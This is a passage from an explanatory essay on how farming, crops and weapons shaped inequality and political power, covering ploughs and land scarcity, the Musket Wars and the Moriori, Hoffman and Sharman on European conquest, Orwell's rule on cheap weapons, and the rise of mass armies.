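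Ploughs, or assets like them, may also have changed how long a family's advantage lasted. Among recent small-scale societies, the transmission of material wealth between generations (β) averages only 0.089 for hoe farmers, against 0.605 for plough farmers and herders. Bowles and Fochesato calculate that, if ancient societies were similar, stronger transmission alone would account for about 35% of the rise in inequality between the first two rows, and bigger swings in luck for about 52%. The rest would come from the two acting together. Luck may have mattered more because plough farmers relied on fewer foods, lived closer together and shared less.

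### States and slaves

High inequality before states was usually short-lived. Bowles and Fochesato argue that it became permanent when rulers could protect the property of the rich. They call the first such governments, in Mesopotamia, proto-states. Palaces and temples dominated them, but kings depended on powerful families and councils and had no monopoly on force. Even so, the proto-states had an average Gini of 0.706, about the same as the 0.695 average for later states up to 2000 CE, excluding those that relied heavily on slaves.

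Slavery raised inequality further, to a Gini of around 0.8 in the Roman Empire. It turned labour, which every free person has, into something a rich man could own and leave to his sons. That figure is too low, because it counts enslaved people as owning nothing but does not count them as part of their owners' wealth. Bowles and Fochesato show the effect of counting them with an imaginary population of thirty, in which one man owns ten plots and nineteen slaves, and ten free households own one plot each. The Gini is 0.78 for land, but 0.87 for all wealth if each slave is worth as much as a plot.

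In this record inequality rose before proto-states appeared, which suggests that the early rich did not need a state to get rich. But Bowles and Fochesato admit that the effects of tools and government cannot be separated cleanly. Every proto-state in their data was land-limited, so there is no hoe-farming proto-state to compare them with. Customs of storage and ownership probably changed along with the plough, too. A single Gini estimated from archaeological remains is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that is 0.377 wide on average. Averages over many sites are more reliable, but sixteen sites is a small sample.

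### Can both findings be right?

Kerig and colleagues found no robust effect of ploughs on inequality, while Bowles and Fochesato found a large effect of land-limited farming. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Kerig and colleagues used only house sizes within a settlement. Bowles and Fochesato also used storage, land and grave goods, and adjusted their figures for people missing from the data, such as the landless. This is one reason their Ginis are higher throughout.

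The time window is only a partial explanation. It matters a great deal for crops, because 2,000 years covers only the beginning of the rise that Kohler and colleagues found. It matters less for ploughing in Western Asia. Kerig and colleagues date the spread of ploughing there to about 3500 BCE, so their window runs to 1500 BCE and includes the age of the Mesopotamian proto-states. Their raw figures for the region show moderately more inequality after ploughing began, but they found no robust change in their statistical model.

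More importantly, Kerig and colleagues compared whole regions before and after a date, while Bowles and Fochesato compared sites by how people there farmed. A region can have plenty of ploughs and still contain many villages with land to spare, so averaging its villages would hide the effect of land scarcity.

In *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) directly tested the role of scarcity. They classified sites around the world as labour-limited or land-limited, using evidence such as crop remains, cattle bones, terraces, irrigation works and written records. House sizes had an average Gini of 0.239 at the 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at the 442 land-limited ones. Land-limited sites were more unequal in every major region, and the difference also appeared in storage space.

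Their results suggest that the plough was one of several routes to scarce land. In the Americas, where there were no animals to pull ploughs, land became scarce when people built terraces, canals and drained fields. These works took enormous labour to build, and powerful groups could then take them over. In Western Asia and Europe, early farmers already used cattle for traction, often on small, intensively worked plots. So ploughs were neither necessary for a land-limited economy nor sufficient to produce one. This is the best way to reconcile the two findings, although it means the plough mattered less than Bowles and Fochesato argue.

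Ploughs may have made inequality last. After farming began, inequality in the Americas rose and then fell, while in Eurasia and Africa it kept climbing. Bogaard and colleagues attribute the difference to land-limited systems in the Americas, which depended on human labour alone and were easier to lose. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* reports a similar contrast. Conflict and unequal housing rose together in both Southwest Asia and south-eastern North America, but they persisted together only in Southwest Asia, where land-limited farming took hold.

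This is not quite independent confirmation of the plough argument, because Fochesato worked on both studies and Bogaard helped develop the original theory. Some of the written evidence used for the classification, such as records of rich households lending oxen to sharecroppers, is itself evidence of inequality. Coverage is also uneven, with only two land-limited sites in North America and one labour-limited site in Mesoamerica.

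Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were exceptions. Both were large cities with land-limited farming, yet their houses were relatively equal. Both also seem to have had collective government. Scarce land gave people a chance to monopolise it, but institutions apparently stopped them in some places.

*Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) covers the large plain around the middle Danube, in central Europe, from the first farmers, about 6000 BCE, to 1000 BCE. Ploughs may have reached the plain as early as the fifth millennium BCE, yet inequality barely changed. The average Gini for houses was 0.210 in the earlier part of the period and 0.202 in the later part, while inequality in burials went from 0.73 to 0.75.

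Duffy and colleagues think that people in the basin avoided lasting inequality partly by moving away. The average life of a settlement fell from 398 years to 214, and land was rarely so scarce that a discontented family had nowhere to go. People also buried valuables with the dead, which took them out of circulation. If this is right, the basin had the tool but not the scarcity of land, which is consistent with the model. But the evidence for the later period is thin. Only eleven Bronze Age settlements had enough recognisable houses to measure, and almost no houses survive from between 3800 and about 2000 BCE. A family that was rich in cattle but lived in a flimsy hut would not show up in this evidence.

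### Why rulers preferred grain

Another theory focuses on the crop instead of the tool. It concerns appropriability, which is how easily others can seize or tax what a technology produces. Wheat ripens at a predictable time, farmers must cut it within a few weeks, and the dry grain keeps for years, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry off what he takes. Cassava is harder to seize or tax because it can stay in the ground for months until its grower needs it, and it rots within days of being dug up. The political scientist James Scott wrote that "History records no cassava states", in a passage that Bowles and Fochesato quote.

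That pattern alone does not prove that grain produced rulers, since rulers may have made their subjects grow grain. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali used soil and climate to estimate how many more calories land could yield under cereals than under roots and tubers. A ruler cannot change the climate, so if societies on land that favours cereals have more layers of government, the crop probably led to the government. They found that these societies did have more layers, and found no similar effect from the land's overall productivity.

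They also studied the period after 1492, when ships carried maize, potatoes and cassava between continents. The new crops changed what grew best in many places, and political hierarchy grew where the change favoured cereals. Comparing the same places before and after makes this evidence more useful, although European conquest and trade were transforming much of the world at the same time.

If Mayshar, Moav and Pascali are right, the surplus theory reverses cause and effect. Productive land led to rulers only where the harvest was easy to take, and rulers could take grain even from farmers who had little to spare. On their theory, grain farmers did not fully control the most important technology of their age. They knew how to grow the crop and did all the work, but much of the grain went to people who did not grow it.

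Bowles and Fochesato find the statistical support convincing but question the theory's timing. In western Eurasia, people were growing cereals and irrigating fields many millennia before the first proto-states, so a taxable crop cannot explain why states arose when they did. Hawaii is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the theory, because its farmers supported a state by growing sweet potatoes among other crops. Turchin and colleagues, as the previous section described, found no significant effect of grain on the growth of states. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali measured political hierarchy, so their results provide little evidence about how unequal households were under a given ruler.

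### Unequal foragers

Some societies were unequal without farming. At Sungir, in Russia, people buried two children with lavish goods at least 24,000 years ago. The children could hardly have earned such wealth, so the graves may be evidence of inherited rank. But Bowles and Fochesato cite a standard survey of 29 burial sites from the period, and none of the others has anything comparable. A single rich grave can reflect grief or ritual as well as rank.

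Storage is better evidence because it shows who had food. At Mezin, a settlement of mammoth hunters in eastern Europe, six of the eight known storage pits were near one dwelling. If archaeologists have found all the pits, that household controlled about 96% of the village's storage. The dwelling also had plenty of jewellery, including fossil shells from about 800 kilometres away. But at other sites in the region, households had similar amounts of storage to one another, and the inequality at Mezin did not spread or last.

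Rank was more durable on the Pacific coast of North America, where people lived mainly by fishing. Kohler and colleagues report house-size Ginis of up to 0.38 for sixteen settlements there, dating from 1000 BCE to about 900 CE. The highest is above the average for the first 3,000 years of farming. The best fishing and shellfish sites were few, stayed in one place and produced food reliably, so a family or lineage could defend them. In this respect, a good salmon run is more like an irrigated field than the scattered game of a mobile hunter.

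Later peoples of this coast, including the Tlingit and the Haida, had hereditary nobles and kept slaves, many of them war captives or the children of captives. Much of this inequality does not show in floor plans, because many slaves lived in their owners' houses.

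## Did better weapons decide who won and who survived?

Guns are a better test of what control over a technology does than early farming, which spread without anyone controlling it. Guns were expensive and came from a few sellers, and the people who got them first could use them against neighbours who had none.

New Zealand in the early nineteenth century comes close to a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison that resembles one a scientist might set up. The Māori tribes, or *iwi*, had similar customs and hand weapons. European ships then brought muskets, which reached some iwi years before others. Fighting followed, which historians usually call the Musket Wars.

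### The Musket Wars

Māori first used muskets in battle around 1807, and the side that had them lost. About 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, an iwi (tribe) from the far north of New Zealand, had set out with a few muskets to fight two rival iwi. According to *The Musket Wars*, a programme from the public broadcaster RNZ, Murupaenga, a commander of the rival Ngāti Whātua, ordered his men to drop to the ground as Ngāpuhi fired. The shots passed over them, and they reached Ngāpuhi before anyone could reload. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi survivor, hid in a swamp and watched his relatives die. He came to believe that Ngāpuhi would be unbeatable if they had enough muskets.

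Hongi encouraged missionaries to settle nearby because he expected trade to follow them. From 1818, according to NZHistory, the government's history website, Ngāpuhi war parties with muskets caused great destruction across the North Island. In 1821 Hongi came home from a visit to England with about 300 more muskets. The next year he led some 3,000 warriors against Mātakitaki, a group of fortresses where about 5,000 Waikato Māori were sheltering. Up to 1,500 of the defenders died, many of them in the panic caused by the unfamiliar gunfire. As people fled, a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed, and the crowd trampled or smothered those who fell.

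Other iwi now had to buy muskets or risk having to flee. The area around modern Auckland was mostly deserted from 1825 to 1835. Traders wanted up to 200 baskets of potatoes or 25 pigs for one gun. War captives grew much of that food, so a successful raid let an iwi buy more guns, which made the next raid easier. Some traders also gave a musket for two preserved human heads, and captors killed hundreds of people to supply the heads. The arms race therefore widened the gap between well-armed iwi and the rest, and it also widened inequality by making more people captives who worked for others.

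Ngāpuhi's lead lasted only about ten years. The Waikato leader at Mātakitaki, Te Wherowhero, escaped and made peace with Hongi through a marriage between their families. In 1828, the year Hongi died of a wound, Te Wherowhero led the first of several successful campaigns in the north. By then many iwi had muskets and were redesigning their fortresses with deep trenches and raised firing positions. The historian James Belich, quoted by RNZ, argues that the wars began because some Māori had muskets and potatoes and ended because everyone had them. In 1858 Te Wherowhero became the first Māori king.

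A group that lost to rivals with muskets could still win later wars. In 1822 musket-armed rivals from Waikato drove Te Rauparaha and his iwi, Ngāti Toa, from their home on the west coast. Within a few years he had seized new territory around Kāpiti Island and was invading the South Island. By 1833 the South Islanders were attacking him.

The usual estimate of deaths in the Musket Wars is 20,000, out of a population of perhaps 100,000, but sources differ on the period and causes of death it covers. NZHistory's *Musket Wars* gives it as the number killed between 1818 and the early 1830s. RNZ gives it as a best guess for 38 years of fighting, an average of about 530 deaths a year, and includes deaths from European diseases that war parties and refugees probably helped to spread.

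### What mattered besides muskets

Some historians think potatoes mattered more than guns. Potatoes were easier to grow than *kūmara* (sweet potato) and carried fewer ritual restrictions, so the best gardeners, who were often the best warriors, could spend more time fighting. Potatoes also kept well on long marches. Angela Ballara argues in *Taua* that the wars were about custom and settling old scores, and that Māori would have fought them anyway, with fewer deaths. Paul D'Arcy doubts that muskets gave much advantage by themselves. He points to battles across the Pacific where warriors rushed musketeers as they reloaded, as Murupaenga's men did.

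Comparing iwi cannot separate the effect of muskets from that of new crops and missionaries, because Ngāpuhi lived where the ships called and got all three early. It is just as hard to explain the end of the Musket Wars by guns alone, because Christianity was spreading and disease had weakened everyone.

Custom also affected what winners did with their victories. Hongi almost never occupied the land of people he defeated. He wanted *mana* (prestige) and *utu* (the restoring of balance after a wrong), and he named his muskets after famous Ngāpuhi defeats. The same kind of weapons helped Kamehameha win battles too, but he used them to unite Hawaii in a lasting state under his own rule.

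### The Moriori

In late 1835 about 900 people from two iwi, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They had moved south from Taranaki, in the North Island, during the wars. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, an entry in the national encyclopedia, records that their ship made two trips. Most of the about 470 people on the first trip were sick when they landed because they hadn't had enough food or water.

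The islanders, the Moriori, had outlawed killing centuries earlier under Nunuku's law. They welcomed and fed the newcomers. When the newcomers began walking the land to claim it, 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. Te Ara reports that the younger men wanted to fight, since Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that the law was a covenant with their gods and that nobody could break it.

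The invaders killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many from introduced diseases. According to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles historical Māori and Moriori claims, the Moriori had numbered at least 2,000 before Europeans arrived. By 1901, 31 were left on the main island.

Muskets probably mattered less in the Chatham Islands than in the battles on the New Zealand mainland. The invaders had guns, but half of them arrived sick and the Moriori outnumbered them. The Moriori kept to their law of peace and did not fight, which may have decided the outcome as much as any weapon did. Nobody can know who would have won if they had fought.

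A colonial court later made the invaders' hold on the land permanent. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but did nothing about the enslavement until the late 1850s. When the Native Land Court divided up the land in 1870, it gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840, although Moriori custom did not recognise conquest as a source of rights to land. The court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori and less than 3% to Moriori, even though just under 100 Moriori and only about 20 Māori were living on the islands.

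The Moriori did not die out, although New Zealand schoolbooks gave generations of children that impression. Their trust now has 872 registered adult members and 860 children.

### Diamond's argument from geography

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond used the Moriori as a small-scale example of how world history worked. Moriori and Māori had the same Polynesian ancestors, but the Chathams were too cold for tropical crops. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) with the Moriori recounts their tradition that the voyager Kahu planted kūmara there and left when it failed. So the Moriori remained a small population of foragers. In the warmer north of New Zealand, farming supported many more people, who fought often and became good at it.

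Diamond explains European conquest in the same way. Eurasia had most of the plants and large animals that people could domesticate, and crops spread easily east and west through similar climates. Farming fed dense populations, which could support smiths, soldiers, scribes and states. Living close to livestock and to one another also exposed Eurasians to diseases, and the survivors acquired some resistance. When the Spaniards reached the Americas, they therefore brought steel, horses, guns and smallpox. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa amid an army that Diamond puts at 80,000. Smallpox had already killed an earlier emperor and set off a civil war.

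In Diamond's account, weapons are one link in a chain of causes that begins with geography. This explains well why the Incas did not conquer Spain, but less well why Spain, rather than China, conquered the Incas. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), points out that the Chinese and Japanese would have had the same biological advantage. China had also invented gunpowder. Diamond suggests that mountains and coastlines kept Europe divided among rival states. Hoffman tries to explain why that rivalry produced better weapons when rivalries elsewhere did not.

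### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman compares early modern Europe to a tournament in which kings and princes competed for glory and the revenue of conquered land, and the losers got nothing. They had learned from childhood to seek glory in war, and the rulers of major states risked little personally if they lost, so they taxed and spent heavily to win. Fighting showed which guns, tactics and supply systems worked. The other rulers then copied the victor, so the next war began with better weapons and methods.

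A standard economic model of contests shows when rulers will compete in this way. Suppose two rulers want a prize worth P. They raise forces z₁ and z₂, which cost them c₁ and c₂ per unit in money and political trouble. Ruler 1's chance of winning is z₁/(z₁ + z₂). If each chooses the best response to the other, their combined forces are

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

and ruler 1's expected gain, before any fixed cost of going to war, is

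P × [c₂/(c₁ + c₂)]²

If the prize is worth 100 and forces cost each ruler 1 per unit, the two rulers raise 50 units in total and each expects to gain 25. If ruler 2's subjects resist taxes, so that his forces cost 3 per unit, the total falls to 25 units and his expected gain to 6.25. If entering a war also costs 10, he will stay out and there will be no war. Frequent, expensive war therefore requires a rich prize, low costs and evenly matched rivals.

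Hoffman developed the theory in a book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). In a review, Eloranta (2016) lists its four conditions for European dominance:

- Rulers fought frequent wars.
- They spent heavily and consistently on them.
- They used and improved gunpowder weapons in particular.
- Little stood in the way of military innovation.

Hoffman argues that other powers failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Eighteenth-century India had frequent wars, but raising taxes and centralising finance was too difficult politically. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns defeated all their rivals, which ended the military competition. China's main enemies were nomads, against whom mounted archers were more useful than early guns, and the archers' weapons could be improved only a little.

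### What guns cost and how fast they fired

Hoffman's best evidence is the price of weapons. If many small workshops compete, the price of a gun should be close to the cost of making it. So when guns get cheaper relative to wages, metal and wood, gunmakers must have become more productive. By this measure, productivity in French cannon-making rose by about 0.6% a year between 1463 and 1785, and in English cannon-making by 1.4% a year between 1382 and 1439. Most pre-industrial trades managed 0.1% or less. Productivity in French musket-making grew no faster than that, but the measure leaves out improvements in the guns themselves. The fastest growth was in Frankfurt, where metalworkers learned to make early handguns with less copper. Their productivity rose by 3% a year between 1399 and 1431, enough to cut the cost by about 60%.

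For the French army, Hoffman also estimates how often an average infantryman could fire successfully:

| Approximate date | Attempts per minute | Share that fired | Guns per infantryman | Successful shots per infantryman per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 1700 | 1 | 67% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1750 | 3 | 67% | 1 | 2.00 |

That is a tenfold rise in 150 years. The flintlock, which replaced a mechanism that needed a burning cord, accounts for only about 13% of the rise. The ramrod and the paper cartridge made loading faster, and the bayonet let armies give guns to the men who had carried pikes.

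The comparison with Asia is much weaker. Hoffman finds that muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in England or France, relative to food. But he has only two Chinese prices, both from one official who wanted the army to adopt Western arms, and food was cheap in China, which raises the ratio. The ordinary Chinese musket cost 150 grams of silver, against 76 to 117 grams in England and France. The other Chinese musket cost 374 grams, but it may have been a special weapon. Hoffman says these prices are too few for firm conclusions.

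The direction of trade is better evidence. European gunfounders and officers sold their skills from the Middle East to East Asia, and little expertise moved the other way. After the naval battle of Lepanto, Venetian founders judged captured Ottoman cannon fit only for melting down, and even then they had to add better metal. Still, Hoffman doesn't think weapons alone explain the conquests. He also points to finance, training, organisation and divisions among Europe's opponents.

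### Sharman's objection

In *Myths of military revolution*, the international relations scholar Sharman (2018) rejects the whole approach because the supposed sources of European armies' strength were missing from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Kings in Europe fielded huge armies of drilled musketeers, but the forces that went overseas were tiny, many were partly private, and they almost never fought in that way. An arms race within Europe therefore cannot explain victories in places such as Mexico if the armies it produced stayed in Europe.

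Jason Sharman offers other explanations in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). In the Americas, Europeans owed much of their success to disease and to local allies, such as the thousands who fought alongside Hernán Cortés in Mexico. In Asia and Africa, they got their trading posts largely by deferring to far stronger rulers. According to the publisher's summary, carried in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans did dominate the oceans, but by default, because the great land empires had little interest in war and trade at sea.

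Some Asian powers did take an interest in sea power. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel* examines the Ya'rubi dynasty of Oman and the Zheng family's maritime empire in China, and concludes that European technology gave sailors an advantage, but one that could be overcome. Zheng forces took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662, and the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698.

Hoffman and Sharman disagree mainly about whether better guns in Europe meant more power elsewhere. Hoffman's data on prices and firing rates show that the guns improved, but not that they won wars in Asia. He accepts that European methods had only a limited effect in India at first, because fast-moving cavalry dominated warfare there. In his account, the effect became enormous only in the late eighteenth century, with European officers and lighter field guns.

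India is also where Sharman's case is weakest. The British began to win large territories there in the 1750s, before industry could have helped them much, and European military methods mattered in those wins. But it was local soldiers and money that made those methods effective. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian, Indian bankers lent it money, and after it took over Bengal's taxes it became richer than any of its Indian rivals.

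The evidence favours Sharman on land warfare in Asia and Africa before about 1750. Europeans had a real advantage at sea much earlier, as Hoffman says, and his account explains more and more of land warfare from the late eighteenth century. Europe's military advantage after industrialisation is much less disputed. Eloranta cites Britain's two victories over China in the Opium Wars as ample proof of how far China had fallen behind.

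### Steamships, quinine and Adwa

If better weapons decide who wins, conquest should have sped up as the gap in weapons widened, and it did speed up in the nineteenth century. Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe by 1800, by the estimate Hoffman uses, and ruled 84% of it by 1914, according to the New York Journal of Books' *Empires of the Weak*.

Steamships could carry guns up rivers against the wind and the current. In 1841 the British steamer *Nemesis* fought in shallow waters near Canton that large sailing warships could not enter. Machine guns and quick-firing rifles made some battles very one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan, in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50. In 1600, no European army had a comparable advantage over the Mughals or the Ottomans.

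Quinine was as important as guns to the European conquest of tropical Africa, because without it armies would have fallen sick before they could use their better weapons. Europeans had been on the West African coast with firearms since the fifteenth century but had conquered very little of the interior. African states were strong, and many had bought guns from European merchants. Malaria also killed many of the newcomers. In 1841 fever killed about a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger. In 1854 the Europeans on another expedition took quinine every day, and none of them died.

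Ethiopia is the main exception. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, the emperor Menelik II destroyed an invading Italian army of fewer than 20,000 men and kept his country independent. Adwa shows that an agrarian country could beat an industrial one, but Menelik's army also had modern weapons. He had spent years buying rifles and some artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's, and his army was several times larger than the Italian one. Because the two sides' weapons were roughly equal, numbers, leadership and knowledge of the ground mattered more. The battle also fits George Orwell's rule that cheap, simple weapons help the weak.

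The imported rifles that closed the gap between Ethiopia and Italy also opened gaps within north-east Africa. Menelik used them to conquer peoples to the south who had few of their own.

Ethiopia could buy modern weapons but could not make them in quantity. That mattered when Italy invaded again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas. Several governments at first refused to sell arms to either side, which hurt Ethiopia far more than Italy, because Italy made its own. Ethiopia fell within months and remained under occupation until 1941. Access to weapons had been enough to win one battle and keep the country free for forty years, but relying on foreign sellers was less secure than controlling production.

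### How long does a lead last?

Ngāpuhi's lead lasted about a decade, while Eurasians had steel and horses for thousands of years before anyone in the Americas did. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) studied what makes weapons spread. It used the Seshat databank and the same societies as the 2022 study, in which iron and cavalry predicted the growth of states. The team recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, including projectiles, armour, animals and fortifications. They combined these into one score and tested what predicted a region's score a century later.

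Contact with other societies mattered more than a state's size, the sophistication of its government, its infrastructure or its use of writing and money, none of which had a detectable effect. Regions closer to the Silk Routes, the trade network that linked eastern and western Eurasia, acquired better weapons, as did societies whose languages were related to those of well-armed peoples. Weapons also improved as the world's population grew, perhaps because more people meant more inventors, and as iron and cavalry spread. Being close to well-armed regions had no significant effect once the model included the other factors.

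These results suggest that a powerful state could not count on its size to stay ahead, because its weapons spread to others along the routes between them. The lead passed from region to region, mostly within a belt of farming empires south of the Eurasian steppe, and latecomers advanced faster as they joined the network. Leads should therefore last longest where there is least contact. New Zealand and the Chathams fit this pattern. On the mainland, traders sold muskets to anyone who could pay, and the gap closed quickly. The Moriori of the Chathams first met Europeans only in 1791, and muskets reached them in the hands of invaders.

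The study moves in steps of a century, so it would miss a lead as short as Ngāpuhi's, and it stops at the Industrial Revolution. Distance from the Silk Routes may partly measure something else about the middle of Eurasia. Turchin and colleagues also cannot yet tell whether a region that suddenly acquired the leaders' weapons had bought or copied them, or had been conquered by an army that already had them. Both would look like catching up in the data, although conquest might have left the people who had been behind dead or enslaved.

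## Cheap weapons, costly weapons and who rules

Weapons can also affect who ranks above whom within a society. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" as long as nothing can counter it.

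His main example was the flintlock musket, which worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. He thought it made the success of the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so even poor nations could fight for their independence. After that, in his view, every advance in weapons favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest.

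Orwell said only that the rule was generally true, and he had no doubt that people could find exceptions. The rule also covers both a weak country's ability to resist a strong one and a people's freedom from their own rulers, which need not occur together. Ethiopia used imported rifles to keep out a stronger country at Adwa, but its people remained the subjects of an emperor.

### From the price of a weapon to the rank of a soldier

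In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski came closer than Orwell to explaining in detail how a cheap weapon helps common people. According to the summary in HNN's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he held that economic power ultimately depends on the ability to use or threaten violence, so those who control the armed forces almost always form the top stratum. They may be the army's commanders, or aristocrats or rich men who pay for it.

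Andreski's best-known idea is the military participation ratio, the share of a population under arms. He argued that inequality tends to be lower where this share is high, because rulers who depend on many fighters cannot treat them all badly.

The price of weapons affects how large a share of the population a ruler can arm. Suppose a king with 100,000 subjects can spend 10,000 silver coins a year on his army. If an armoured horseman costs 20 coins a year, the king can keep 500 of them, or 0.5% of the population. He can give each horseman an estate and let the other 99.5% do the farming. If a musketeer costs one coin a year, the king can keep 10,000, or 10% of the population. He cannot give them all estates, and he would struggle to defeat them if they rebelled.

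Who can use a weapon depends on skill as well as price. A longbow was cheap, but an archer needed years of practice, so bows could arm the common people only where many of them trained.

Even a king who needs 10,000 soldiers may not have to offer them much, because he can force them to serve. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that very large armies need conscription, since paying every soldier a market wage would require ruinous taxes. Conscripts can demand something in return only if they can refuse together, desert in large numbers or vote.

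Yagil Levy calls this *convertibility*, a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into civilian rewards, especially rights. He lists the participation ratio as only one of five variables that affect this ability. Andreski did not think a high ratio was enough either. He expected future armies to recruit widely but control their members strictly, and he predicted that this would increase stratification.

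### Hunting weapons and would-be chiefs

Spears and bows are among the cheapest weapons, since hunters can make their own. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that these weapons helped foragers restrain anyone who tried to dominate them.

He compares people with chimpanzees, which fight without weapons. Several male chimpanzees need ten to twenty minutes of ferocious attack to kill one stranger. A man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a stronger man quickly, from a distance or while he sleeps. A group of armed men can kill him with little risk to themselves.

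Boehm cites a case that the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari in southern Africa. A man named /Twi had killed three people. The community ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows until, one informant said, "he looked like a porcupine". After he died, the women and men stabbed his body with spears. Because everyone had taken part, his relatives could not single out one killer for revenge.

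Boehm estimates conservatively that weapons could have changed human politics by 500,000 years ago. The evidence is indirect, because wooden spears rarely survive and nobody can observe the politics of the people who used them. He thinks people also had to form large, stable coalitions and agree that nobody should dominate. Captive female chimpanzees have jointly rejected would-be dominant males without weapons, so the ability to organise against a bully may predate weapons.

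Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had hunting weapons too, but some of them also had hereditary nobles and slaves. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, offer an explanation that could apply to them. Once people can accumulate wealth, an ambitious man can buy allies and pay guards, so his subordinates can no longer easily kill him, even if weapons cost no more than before.

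McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, distinguish a weak form of equality, with no real political hierarchy, from stronger forms. They suggest that shared access to the means of coercion may explain only the weak form. An armed band can, for example, stop a man from giving orders without making him share his food.

### The stirrup and the knight

The most famous attempt to trace a ruling class to a piece of military equipment is historian Lynn White Jr.'s *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). Hemming recounts the argument and its reception in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*. White held that in the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel realised that stirrups would brace a rider, so that he could strike much harder with a lance. In White's account, Martel therefore moved from infantry to cavalry and granted his warriors land on which to raise warhorses. White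 argued that this was the origin of feudalism, in which lords gave land to vassals in return for loyalty and military service.

Stirrups were simple, but horses, armour and training were expensive. White's theory fits Orwell's rule because, in his account, a small class of professionals replaced free peasants who had also been soldiers as fighting became more expensive.

The evidence did not support White. Peter Sawyer accused him of technical determinism in 1963, and in 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published detailed evidence against his theory. Pictures from the period suggest that western Europeans did not use stirrups until at least a century after Martel's supposed discovery. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066.

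Practical tests also undermined the theory by showing that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman saddle with four horns that held the rider in place, and the historian Ann Hyland tried one on her own horse. John Sloan adds that White had to explain why stirrups should be linked so uniquely with Martel's dynasty.

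These objections refute the argument about the stirrup, but not the idea that expensive cavalry favours a warrior elite, since horsemen were costly with or without stirrups. But cost alone cannot explain why Frankish warriors held land in return for service, and historians still debate the origin of that arrangement. The cost of a horseman also depends on the society. On the Eurasian steppe, herders rode as part of their daily work, so a ruler could raise cavalry from ordinary men.

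### Muskets, railways and conscripts

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), which covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, reports that the average share of the population under arms changed little from the seventeenth century through the nineteenth. If muskets helped common people by bringing more of them into armies, that share should have risen as muskets spread. Armies did grow in absolute size. In war years, the average army nearly doubled from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth and almost tripled from the eighteenth to the nineteenth. The big change came in the twentieth century, when the average army was 5.7 times larger than in the nineteenth.

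They tested three possible turning points in the size of armies. Many scholars choose 1789, when the French Revolution began, because they believe it introduced the idea of a whole nation in arms. The other two were 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, and 1970, a threshold in the development of cruise missiles. Armies grew significantly after 1859 and shrank significantly after 1970, both in absolute size and as a share of the population, but they did not grow significantly after 1789.

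Railways mattered so much because they could keep millions of soldiers fed. Earlier armies ate what they found on the march or what wagons could bring, and Napoleon's had to keep moving partly to avoid starving. The telegraph let generals command armies of the new size.

Governments that wanted big armies might have built more railways, in which case the link would run the other way. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that, with a few exceptions, governments expecting war took control of railways and influenced their routes but did not build more track. They have no similar check for cruise missiles, so their result for those is less secure. They also find signs that nationalism and railways reinforced each other. Patriotism may have made citizens willing to fight, but armies could not have used so many of them without railways.

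Autocrats made good use of muskets too. Every year, Napoleon's government forced tens of thousands of civilians to leave home and serve for several years, according to *Drafting the Great Army*, a study of conscription under his rule. Many dodged the draft, and rich men could pay someone else to go in their place. In Russia, the tsars armed conscripted serfs with muskets but did not abolish serfdom until 1861. These soldiers had access to a cheap weapon but did not control it, since their officers decided when they fired and what happened if they refused.

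Rulers made some concessions. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies began to provide public goods and take less for themselves, and also tried to make the population more alike through nation-building. Nation-building could weaken soldiers' bargaining power, because a man who will fight for his nation anyway has less reason to demand something in return.

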